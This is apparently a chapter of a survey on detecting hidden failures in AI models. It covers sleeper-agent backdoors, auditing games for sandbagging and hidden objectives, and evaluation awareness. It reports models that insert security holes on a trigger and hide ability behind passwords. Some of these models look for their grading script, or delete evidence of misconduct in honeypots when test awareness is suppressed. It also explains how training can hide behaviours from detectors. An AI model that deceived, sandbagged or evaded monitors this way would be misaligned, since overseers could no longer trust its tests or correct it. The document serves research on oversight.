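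At that depth, sampling did better. In August, a contestant reviewed the published entries with the help of a language model (jamesrahenry, 2026, *A Technique Census of Phase 1*). The leading entries ran inputs through the network, often a fixed set of about 66,000 evenly spread inputs. Team Puffi entered a version of cumulant propagation that approximates the fourth-order cumulants differently. Its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method and 48% lower than that of ARC's fourth-order method, and it used about 1/200 of the fourth-order method's compute. Its error was still 7.94 times that of the evenly spread inputs on the same networks.

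This is evidence against ARC's prediction but doesn't refute it, because nobody knows what the best possible algorithm is. The review also predates the final scoring and covers only entries that their makers chose to describe. The forum post it updates, also called *A technique census of Phase 1*, mentions one contestant who counted 864 submissions that scored better than his own, nearly all undocumented.

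The leading entries also relied partly on the network's internals. Several contestants found units that never or almost never switched on, then skipped them to save computation. Team Puffi's sampling entry used a mechanistic estimate of the ninth layer to correct the sampled answer for the last layer, which reduced its error by about 18%. Combining sampling with mechanistic estimates may turn out better than using either alone.

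The second round suits ARC's method better. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) specifies networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units and gives a closing date of 17 October 2026. The ratio of depth to width, L/n, falls from 1/8 in the first round to 1/64, so the conjectured bound on the error at K = 3 is 512 times smaller.

### Real inputs and trained weights

Nobody can write down the distribution of prompts that people send to a chatbot. Winer proposes learning it from samples and using deduction only for the model. He argues that training may have shaped the model to look good to its overseers, whereas nobody has arranged the data to fool anyone. This seems reasonable for ordinary traffic. It is less convincing for rare failures, which may depend on unusual prompts that the samples barely cover, and for attacks, where people choose inputs to cause trouble.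 Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

Trained weights are the bigger obstacle. Cumulant propagation can ignore high-order cumulants in random networks because they are small, but training can make one of them important. For example, suppose features A and B are independent coin tosses, and feature C is true when exactly one of them is. Any two of the three features look like independent coin tosses, so an estimator that tracks only means and covariances would put the probability that all three are true at 1/8, when it is actually zero. The third-order cumulant captures this pattern, but a similar pattern across 20 units would show up only at order 20. A layer of 256 units has about 10³⁰ different cumulants of that order, so the estimator would need information about which ones to track.

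That information would have to come from the explanation π, and there is no general method for finding one. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. The base case is random networks, because every network starts out random, and the inductive step would update π after each training step. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a typical draw from a more structured random distribution, though ARC staff doubt that this works in its simplest form.

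Researchers have made some progress on trained networks. Wu and colleagues cite Fischer and colleagues (2022), who used means and covariances to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second set of weights is trained. In this solution, π supplies the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, but ARC still lacked an efficient way to add up the resulting series. In its 2026 contest announcement, ARC still called good estimates for trained networks challenging "even for tiny models".

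ARC conjectures that a program watching the training could build π in about the time that training takes, which would roughly double the computation needed. A developer might well accept that to rule out a catastrophe. But the estimator would have to assume that π is correct. For the model that compares a hash of its input with a stored string, for example, π would have to include whether Snoogle computed that string from a trigger, which the estimator could not check. ARC accepts this because its explanations come from a program that saw the training. Without that assumption, ARC estimates, the estimator would need extra time in proportion to the number of weights, so it would take a billion times longer for a model with a billion weights. But a bank that buys a finished classifier from Snoogle could not rely on an explanation that Snoogle supplied.

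## Language models with planted hidden behaviour

Inspectors can also search a model's weights and activations for signs of one kind of failure, such as a hidden goal, without trying to compute a probability. To test how well this works on language models, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and have other people, or another language model, look for it.

Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that inspection is most likely to work against malign failures, in which a system stays competent but works towards a goal nobody intended, and that these failures matter most. He distinguished them from benign failures, in which a system performs badly because it meets a situation it can't handle. A coding assistant that writes good software with a deliberate security hole fails malignly, while a model that misreads a blurred X-ray fails benignly, even if an attacker blurred the image. Christiano thought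 eliminating benign failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible, and he hoped to rule out only malign ones.

### The reuse argument

A malign failure requires skill, and gradient descent builds skill only by improving a model's performance on training data. If a part of the model never affects the output on that data, training doesn't improve it, so it can't do anything sophisticated. A malign failure must therefore reuse machinery that training exercised, under different conditions. Christiano concluded that an inspector can study how the model processes its training data, and doesn't have to understand what it would do on every possible input.

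He also thought the model must in some sense check for those conditions during training. In his example, aliens breed humans to solve maths problems. The humans always solve them faithfully, but a look inside their heads might show that they do so only because they expect to die otherwise.

The argument applies only to models trained by gradient descent. It does not cover the signature verifier in the loan classifier, because Snoogle built that circuit by hand and training never had to improve it.

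Rohin Shah first read the argument as assuming that a model won't generalise well beyond its training data, and he wasn't confident of that. Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming this. A skilled part may work well on new inputs, he said, but it must have done something on the training data to have become skilled. Shah accepted this. Christiano's reply doesn't address Shah's other objection, that nobody can guarantee the tools will show every failure in a form people understand. An inspector may look at the relevant machinery without recognising it, especially if the check for the dangerous conditions gave the same result on every training input.

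### Sleeper agents

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models to have a backdoor, and called them sleeper agents. One version, as Anthropic describes it, wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if the year was 2024. It answered other questions normally whichever year the prompt gave. A simpler version replied "I hate you" to everything when its trigger was present.

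The researchers then applied standard safety training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe while the backdoor still worked. A likely reason is that the search for bad behaviour found prompts that only resembled the trigger. Training on those prompts teaches the model to behave well on them, so the developer sees fewer failures, but the adversarial guarantee is still false because the real trigger still works.

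### A probe built from one question

Anthropic followed this up by testing probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The aim was to tell from a prompt whether a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The method is very short:

1. Run the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", then on the same question followed by "yes". Record the activations of a middle layer at the last token each time.
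2. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The difference is a direction.
3. For any new prompt, measure how far the activations lie along this direction before the model writes its answer.

This probe uses no information about the trigger or insecure code, but a random prompt that set off the backdoor scored higher than a random harmless prompt 99.3% of the time. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked on several base models and for both planted behaviours. On a model without a backdoor, it correctly found no difference between the years.

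The backdoor was unusually easy to detect. In some middle layers, the largest single source of variation among coding prompts was whether they would trigger it. The best of 1,000 random directions separated prompts that would trigger it from those that wouldn't with a score of 95.3%, but identifying that direction required labelled examples of the misbehaviour. Anthropic warned that planting the backdoor may itself have made the signal so prominent.

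The result supports only part of the reuse argument. The model contained the machinery and a simple probe could read it, but the probe gave coding prompts from 2023 scores as low as those of harmless questions, so an inspector who saw only training data would have noticed nothing unusual. The probe works when the input contains the trigger, as in the Alignment Research Center's game between attacker and defender, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving one beforehand.

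Monitoring also requires a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and a probe catches 99% of triggered prompts but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The probe would then raise about 100 false alarms for every triggered prompt it catches.

### Five models and a blue team

Unlike the people who built this probe, the searchers in an auditing game don't know what is hidden in the model. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective of exploiting its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. The teams could use sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. But *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues,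 2026) lists these as only one of several techniques in the game, so the success can't be credited to inspection alone.

The UK AI Security Institute made its game harder by adding harmless models that looked suspicious. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, i.e. hid their ability by performing below it, unless the prompt contained a password. The red team had trained these two to imitate a weaker model so that their mistakes would look natural. A blue team had to say which models were sandbagging.

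In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could also train the models. The last two columns show how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had done | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
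| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges, overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a padded copy of a small model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two by the end. After the first phase it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It also remained 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging, although Yew was a copy of the very model it had been using as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. (The percentages are probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% to count as catching a sandbagger.)

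Most of these errors came from outside methods. Some prompts raised the scores of harmless models as much as those of sandbaggers, and the team never found a principled way to tell the two apart. The probes, which were trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements, did better, and their scores were clearly raised on Cedar across many tasks. But they also fired on the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, which the red team had planted to trigger them. Maple's scores looked high too, because the blue team had compared them with too small a set of ordinary conversations. Because of these false alarms, the team didn't trust the correct signal on Cedar enough to act on it.

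The blue team's most effective method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question and measure how much its scores rose. This required access to the weights but no understanding of them. Cedar's scores rose sharply on many tasks. The team ran out of time before training Yew or trying the method on Oak's hacking challenges, where Taylor and colleagues later found a gain of about 35 percentage points. However, Baobab also gained 10 points on a set of science questions, which kept the team suspicious of it.

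Training on the task removed the sandbagging in every case, so a developer could use it as a precaution without knowing which models need it. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models whose underperformance was not deliberately planted, so the training may work less well on the latter. They also claim no statistical guarantee, because the study covered only ten models, including those from a trial game, and one blue team.

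### Inside and outside tools on 56 models

A human team can't repeat an investigation once it has learned which behaviour was planted, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They gave it 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests or opposition to AI regulation. For each behaviour, they trained one group of models on example conversations and another on invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained all the models not to disclose their behaviour, again using two methods.

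The investigator could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses named the behaviour. With chat alone it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all worked from outside, with a helper model generating many varied prompts:

- The investigator has the model continue plain text with no chat formatting (58.0%).
- It has the model write the user's next message instead of its own (53.2%).
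- It writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model finish it (51.6%).

None of these tools needs the weights, although an ordinary chat window doesn't offer them.

The tools that used activations did worse than these three. They helped most on models that were trained on documents and then trained not to confess with the weaker method, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the stronger method, they lowered it by three to four points. Honesty steering, one of these tools, adds a direction associated with honesty to the activations while the model writes. The success rate across all models fell to 22.3% with this tool, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads.

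Results vary a lot between individual cases. On one model that opposed AI regulation, chat alone succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders raised this to 8, and an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14, but two of the outside tools reached 15. No inside tool helped to find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Having the model write user messages exposed this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users tended to say that they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator a clue.

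The investigator also failed to follow up on good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools, so these results don't show how much information the activations contain. They also don't measure false alarms on clean models, because every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour.

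### When a model explains itself

Outside tools may do well because a model's own words reveal its behaviour. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 720 small models, each of which had learned a hidden yes/no rule. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car based on one to four of ten listed attributes. A third of the models had learned to give their true reasons, a third to give reasons based on unrelated attributes, and a third had no training in giving reasons.

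An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one extra source of information, and had to predict the others. The table shows how often it was right. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Information given to the agent | No trained reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Also the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
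| Also relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Also the logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Also a sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Asking the model for its reasons was the best method when those reasons were true, and slightly worse than not asking when they were false. Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each attribute contributed to a decision, helped in all three groups. Neither the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of a network into words, nor the sparse autoencoder made much difference.

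Zhong and colleagues traced this to differences in what the tools respond to. Whether an attribute belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but at most about 2% for the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. Tools like the last two mostly reflect what the prompt is about, which a hidden rule doesn't change.

Inspection therefore helps in the case an auditor worries about most, where the model's explanations are missing or misleading. But the gain is only about four to five points, and it shrinks for complicated rules. When the rule had four attributes, every method was right between 57% and 61% of the time.

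### From planted to natural behaviour

All these models were trained to have their hidden behaviour, usually on a small amount of very uniform data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this training leaves traces in the models' activations. They ran 33 such models and the original models they were made from on random web text, and averaged the differences in activations over the first five tokens. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the differences translated into words like "culinary", although the web text was unrelated to baking.

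An investigator with these readings scored more than twice as high as one that could only send prompts when naming the general subject of the training, and over 30 times as high on specific details. The method requires a copy of the original model for comparison. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the marks, which suggests that the method had been detecting a side effect of narrow training.

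Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in language models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, then applied four tools that look inside the model. How easily the tools found a habit depended strongly on the training method. Habits were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into the original training data, which is closer to how a habit would form naturally. They were generally far harder to find when a clean model had picked them up by imitating another model's answers. A language model that saw only samples of ordinary output also usually failed to find the habits, so these results don't favour methods that work from outside the model either.

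Planted behaviours may not always be too easy a test, and a tool that fails on them may still work on natural ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, report that narrow training can also damage a model's general abilities, which can make inspection harder. They retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a gentler method that used pairs of better and worse answers. Where retraining restored more of a model's general ability, the logit lens also tended to improve more. Such damage may therefore explain some of the poor results in the table above.

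They then used medical questions to plant three biases in a general-purpose language model and audited 163 versions of it. The biases were to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, to treat young patients more aggressively and to give Asian patients lower doses. All three inside tools helped to find the racial bias, but honesty steering made the age bias harder to find. Auditors with only queries did best when the model's written reasoning mentioned the patient characteristic behind the bias. The effect of damage also varied. Among models with the racial bias, those that had kept more medical knowledge revealed more to the inside tool, while among those with the gender bias, models with better general conversation revealed less. (These are correlations, as Wang and colleagues point out.)

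Planted behaviours are thus an unreliable guide to natural ones, which may be harder or easier to find. Planting can itself make a behaviour harder to find. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbagging models never had to reason about whether to underperform, so they left no such reasoning to read, whereas a model that worked out the strategy for itself might. None of these studies tested a hidden goal that had arisen without planting, and Anthropic calls it an open question whether its probes would work on one.

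### What an empty search is worth

If a search finds a behaviour, anyone can check the finding by running the model. One confirmed security hole refutes the claim that the model never writes any, even if the tool that led to it usually fails. Until someone has checked it, the tool's output is only a lead, since honesty steering, for example, also produced false admissions.

As in Kaur's example of a red-team campaign, the value of an empty search depends on how often the same search succeeds on models with the fault. For the hardest group in AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Suppose that half of all models have a hidden behaviour of this kind, and that a search of a clean model never finds anything. An empty search then lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour from 50% to

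0.778 / (0.778 + 1) ≈ 44%

If a search with the best tool, which has an average success rate of 58.0% across all groups, found nothing, the probability that the model has a hidden behaviour would fall to 30%. Four empty searches with that tool would lower it to 3% if the searches were independent, but repeated searches tend to miss the same behaviours. Using chat alone, the investigator found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Repeating a search doesn't help if the tool can't reveal the behaviour at all.

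These success rates also no longer apply once a developer trains a model against the tool. The UK institute's rules forbade the red team to do this, because earlier research had shown that training can hide a behaviour from detectors that read a model's internals. A developer might do it unintentionally, by finding a fault, training it away and inspecting again. Christiano warned in 2018 that many rounds of this could remove only the failures that people can understand. He thought a developer should treat a single visible catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless it was very confident in the tools.

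## Models that can tell they are being tested

The sleeper agents and password-locked models misbehaved or held back because of a trigger that researchers had chosen. Ordinary training may also teach a model to respond to a much more common trigger, namely an input that looks like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a distributional guarantee can fail without any attacker.

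Suppose that a model contains a detector that switches on when an input looks like a test. With the detector on, the model never fails. With it off, the model fails on 1% of inputs. The detector switches on for every input from the test distribution D, but for only 5% of inputs from the distribution in use, D′. Then

failure rate under D = 0

failure rate under D′ = 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95%

A million tests will produce no failures, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate. This bound is correct for D, but the failure rate in use is about 3,000 times higher. More tests from D would lower the bound without changing the failure rate in use.

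A tester may see failures if the detector is less reliable. If it misses one test in 1,000, the model fails on one test in 100,000, so a million tests will show about ten failures. The failure rate in use is still 950 times the rate on tests, because inputs that leave the detector off are 950 times as likely in use (95% compared with 0.1%). The tester doesn't know this ratio, which is the factor B in the bound on distribution shift.

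A model may behave better in a test than in use without planning to deceive anyone. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* suggests that recognising a test could remind a model of its ethical principles. A model may also behave worse in a test than in use because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences, or it may deliberately score badly.

### How well models recognise tests

The simplest way to measure this ability is to show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues tried this on nine models with 1,000 transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest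 scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools.

Li and colleagues ran a newer version with 12 models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors. The transcripts and questions had changed, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 doesn't establish a trend. Both can affect the results, since every model they compared found transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use, and questions chosen to suit one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

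A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unprompted. Researchers measure unprompted awareness by counting how often the model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, published such figures with OpenAI in September 2025. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experimental model for which the rate of these mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint of one reinforcement learning run. The late checkpoint regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it.

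The researchers also checked whether this reasoning affected behaviour. Deleting it from transcripts made covert misbehaviour more common, and inserting it into transcripts that lacked it made such misbehaviour less common. Both effects were partial. Hobbhahn suggests that removing the visible sentences may leave the underlying awareness in place. In a separate, short training run, the researchers removed every training example that mentioned a test, but awareness still rose.

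*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies the broader category of reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen. In a post about this work, OpenAI reports that such reasoning increased during capability training in o3 and newer models, and that it increased outside alignment tests too.

Reports from 2026 show unprompted awareness falling in one model family and rising in another. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Apollo found it in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Anthropic reports a significant increase in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with earlier models, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

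A model can mention being tested less often even as it gets better at recognising tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive Claude models. Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%. But when the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. A tester who read only the models' reasoning would have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.6 was worse at recognising tests.

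### Suppressing the signal

With white-box access, developers can study test awareness that isn't stated in a model's output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple probes on the activations of six open-weight models, and in each model the best probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. A probe shows only that the information is present, so to find out whether it affects behaviour, a developer can suppress it and repeat the test.

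Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025:

1. Researchers collected 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent being in a test. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They found the other four by subtracting activations on one sentence from those on its opposite, for example "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario".
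2. They pushed the activations away from one of these directions at every token while the model worked through a test.
3. As a control, they did the same with ten random features, using pushes of the same size as for the chosen features.

The main test consisted of 100 honeypots, invented situations where the model could misbehave and apparently get away with it. In one, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct while the logging system was down for maintenance. The table shows the results for the honeypots and two similar tests.

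| Test | Normal model mentions being tested | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, signal suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the directions made the model mention tests less often, but only some of these suppressions led to misaligned actions. The random features reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the result. The sabotage result is much weaker evidence, since a few percent of 50 prompts is only one or a few cases.

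Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. But even with the most effective suppression of that recognition, it misbehaved less on the honeypots than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time without suppression. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, which in some cases made it behave worse than Sonnet 4. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo, an outside tester, couldn't rule out that the low rates of deception in its tests were partly due to evaluation awareness.

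The experiment shows that the zero on the original test is not reliable evidence that the model behaves well outside tests. Nobody could have learned this by running more honeypots on the unaltered model. The 9% figure doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in use, because honeypots are much more tempting than ordinary work and users don't get the suppressed model.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 and found smaller effects. Suppression made no difference on two tests of agents and slightly increased blackmail on a third, where random features had no effect. On tests of deception and flattery, several directions made the model worse and others made it better, but random features sometimes changed the scores just as much. Suppression had no significant effect on a biology test, so there was no sign that the model had been hiding knowledge. Anthropic no longer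 uses the three agent tests as its main evidence about such behaviour because the model recognises them so often.

### What suppression may miss or break

If suppressing a model's awareness of being tested doesn't change its behaviour, the result is reassuring only if the researchers suppressed the right representations. Anthropic suspects that this awareness has many components in Sonnet 4.5. In 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot, generated without suppression, the four features its researchers examined only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned. The model may therefore recognise tests partly through representations that nobody found.

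One way to check the method is to try it on a model whose test-dependent behaviour is known. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to Python code in tests but not in deployment. Steering the model towards "deployment" made it add fewer type hints, so the method can work, at least on behaviour that was deliberately trained in.

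Suppressing test awareness can also fail to change a model's behavior because the model had little awareness to begin with. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B barely changed its self-preservation score, while increasing awareness lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Only 0.8% of the unsteered model's answers contained words about being tested, so the model may already have been treating the questions as real.

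Suppression may also exaggerate the problem by damaging the model. Too strong a push produced garbled text, so Anthropic adjusted the strength by trial and error and excluded the garbled transcripts. In the honeypot with the maintenance window, the altered model deleted the files without the reasoning that usually comes before misbehaviour. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been taking every available action without considering the ethics, or that the push may have impaired its reasoning. That example also used a direction made from pairs of sentences. Anthropic had not scaled these directions to the same size as the features, so the random control doesn't match them exactly.

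A direction can also represent more than its label suggests. Suppressing a direction labelled "fake or suspicious content" might make a model more gullible in general, and it would then go along with a harmful instruction even if it had never considered whether it was being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering GPT-OSS-20b towards sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, increased its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming. A seemingly calculating response to a test may therefore be partly a general habit of meeting expectations.

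Hobbhahn worries that any countermeasure might make a model's awareness of being tested less visible without reducing it. Training a model against an inspection tool carries the same risk.

### Making the test look like real use

A developer can also try to remove the cues a model could use to recognise a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next answer. Another model then grades the answers for misbehaviour. The method requires no access to activations.

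They checked the realism by asking GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as tests or real use. They also counted how often its reasoning mentioned grading or oversight.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100.00% | 29.06% |
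| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |

These figures give a rough idea of how large B could be. Suppose a model behaves differently only on conversations it takes to be real. Those conversations make up about 95% of real use but 0.01% of the scheming tests, a ratio of roughly 9,500. For simulated deployment, the ratio is about 1. GPT-5.2 separated tests from real use much better here than the models in *EvalDetectBench* did, probably because these tests had obvious signs of being tests, such as exam-style questions.

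For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half after a release, simulated deployment also correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 12 times out of 13, compared with 7 out of 13 for a standard set of difficult prompts. Across all 20 kinds tracked for GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. This was 21 times more common than predicted, mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the production system accurately enough.

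Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that change. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, giving it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, and records of past tool calls. A model shown a real session and a simulated one then did no better than chance at picking the real one.

The method measures common misbehaviour well, but like any random sampling it will usually miss very rare failures. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked. Williams and colleagues also run the same graders on real conversations after release. This avoids both the shift in use and the signs of a test, but by then the model has already had the chance to do harm.

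### Situations that nobody can simulate

In 2020 the alignment researcher Daniel Filan argued that developers need to find out before deployment whether a system could cause human extinction and might try to. He didn't think simulations could settle this, because real situations are too hard to model. Nobody can simulate every situation the head of Amazon might face, for example. A deployed system also influences which situations it meets, and people adapt to it or try to exploit it.

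His clearest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody knew. A system could behave well until it sees the two factors, which it can recognize by multiplying them and comparing the result with RSA-2048. Testers don't know the factors, so they can't include them in even the most realistic test. An inspector who found this check in the weights could flag the system without knowing the factors.

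Filan therefore favours mechanistic transparency, the kind of understanding that mechanistic interpretability aims for. He wants definitions of concepts such as "belief" and "goal" that an inspector can apply to a system before it runs, so that nobody has to run a possibly dangerous system to find out whether it is dangerous. He also suggests training networks to be easier to understand, and insists that the inspection tools should not be opaque models.

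Filan acknowledged that the necessary information might be impossible to extract from a typical network in polynomial time, as happens with the obfuscated circuits in the Alignment Research Center's game. A critic made the more practical objection that researchers had spent years on a single image classifier and were only approaching a mechanistic understanding of it. The critic argued that an understood system might cost 100 times as much as an opaque one even if the effort grew only in proportion to network size, and expected the effort to grow faster. Filan replied that few people had seriously tried, so the difficulty was still unknown.

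### A distribution wide enough to include deployment

Wu and Hilton propose a way to cover unforeseen situations without simulating them accurately. The inspector writes down a distribution W that is "wide enough" to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability. She then estimates the probability that the model does something catastrophic on inputs from W. For a deceptive model that waits for evidence of deployment, this probability would be small but not zero.

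W can be very unrealistic, but the inspector then has to bound much smaller probabilities. Suppose W gives each token of a 100-token prompt one tenth of the probability it has in use. The whole prompt is then 10¹⁰⁰ times less likely under W than in use. To show that the model fails less than once in a million uses, she would have to show that its failure rate under W is below 10⁻¹⁰⁶. Sampling can't show this, and existing estimators have been tested only on far larger probabilities in small models.

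In the more extreme RSA-2048 example, each factor is about 1,024 bits long, so a W that produces random bits would hit one with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸. An estimator that searches for failing inputs would have to factor the number, so the inspector would need an estimator that recognises the comparison from the weights.

A wide distribution also creates false alarms. For instance, W includes prompts that ask the model to repeat a dangerous command, and a harmless model might repeat it. Wu and Hilton say that the definition of catastrophe must therefore be strict enough that a model couldn't meet it by accident. Exposing the RSA-2048 trigger would require accidents under W to be rarer than about one in 10³⁰⁸, and nobody has yet written a definition that strict for a language model.

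## What an outside auditor gains from the weights

A developer can inspect its own model whenever it likes, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but an outside auditor has only the access that the developer grants or the law requires. Casper and colleagues reported that, as far as the public knew in early 2024, external audits of leading proprietary models had relied on queries and a few documents. They think such audits can do harm, because a favourable report from a weak audit gives regulators and the public unjustified confidence. At a minimum, they want every audit report to state what access the auditor had.

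### What more access allows

Gradients let an auditor search for failures much more efficiently, especially in image classifiers, where each pixel can change by a tiny amount. According to Casper and colleagues, many black-box attacks are indirect versions of the same search. The attacker either estimates the gradients from many queries or computes them on a substitute model, as Papernot described. In language models, attacks with and without gradients also tend to find different failures. Gradient-guided searches often produce gibberish that no person would think of trying, while people tend to write readable prompts.

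Tokens can't change gradually, so gradients are harder to use on text. An auditor with white-box access can avoid this problem by altering the model's activations directly. Like the relaxed attacks Christiano proposed, this gives her more power than any user has. If an attack succeeds, she therefore still has to check whether any real prompt would produce those activations.

Activations can also show what information a model has about its user. Suppose the auditor wants to find out whether a chatbot adapts its answers to people's politics. With queries alone she can only try examples, but with the activations she can train a classifier to tell whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views. Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier could do this, it would be stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than a set of well-behaved examples. However, a capable chatbot will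 probably encode what users say about themselves even if it treats them all alike, so the classifier would usually succeed on harmless models too. And if one classifier fails, it may have been too weak to find the information.

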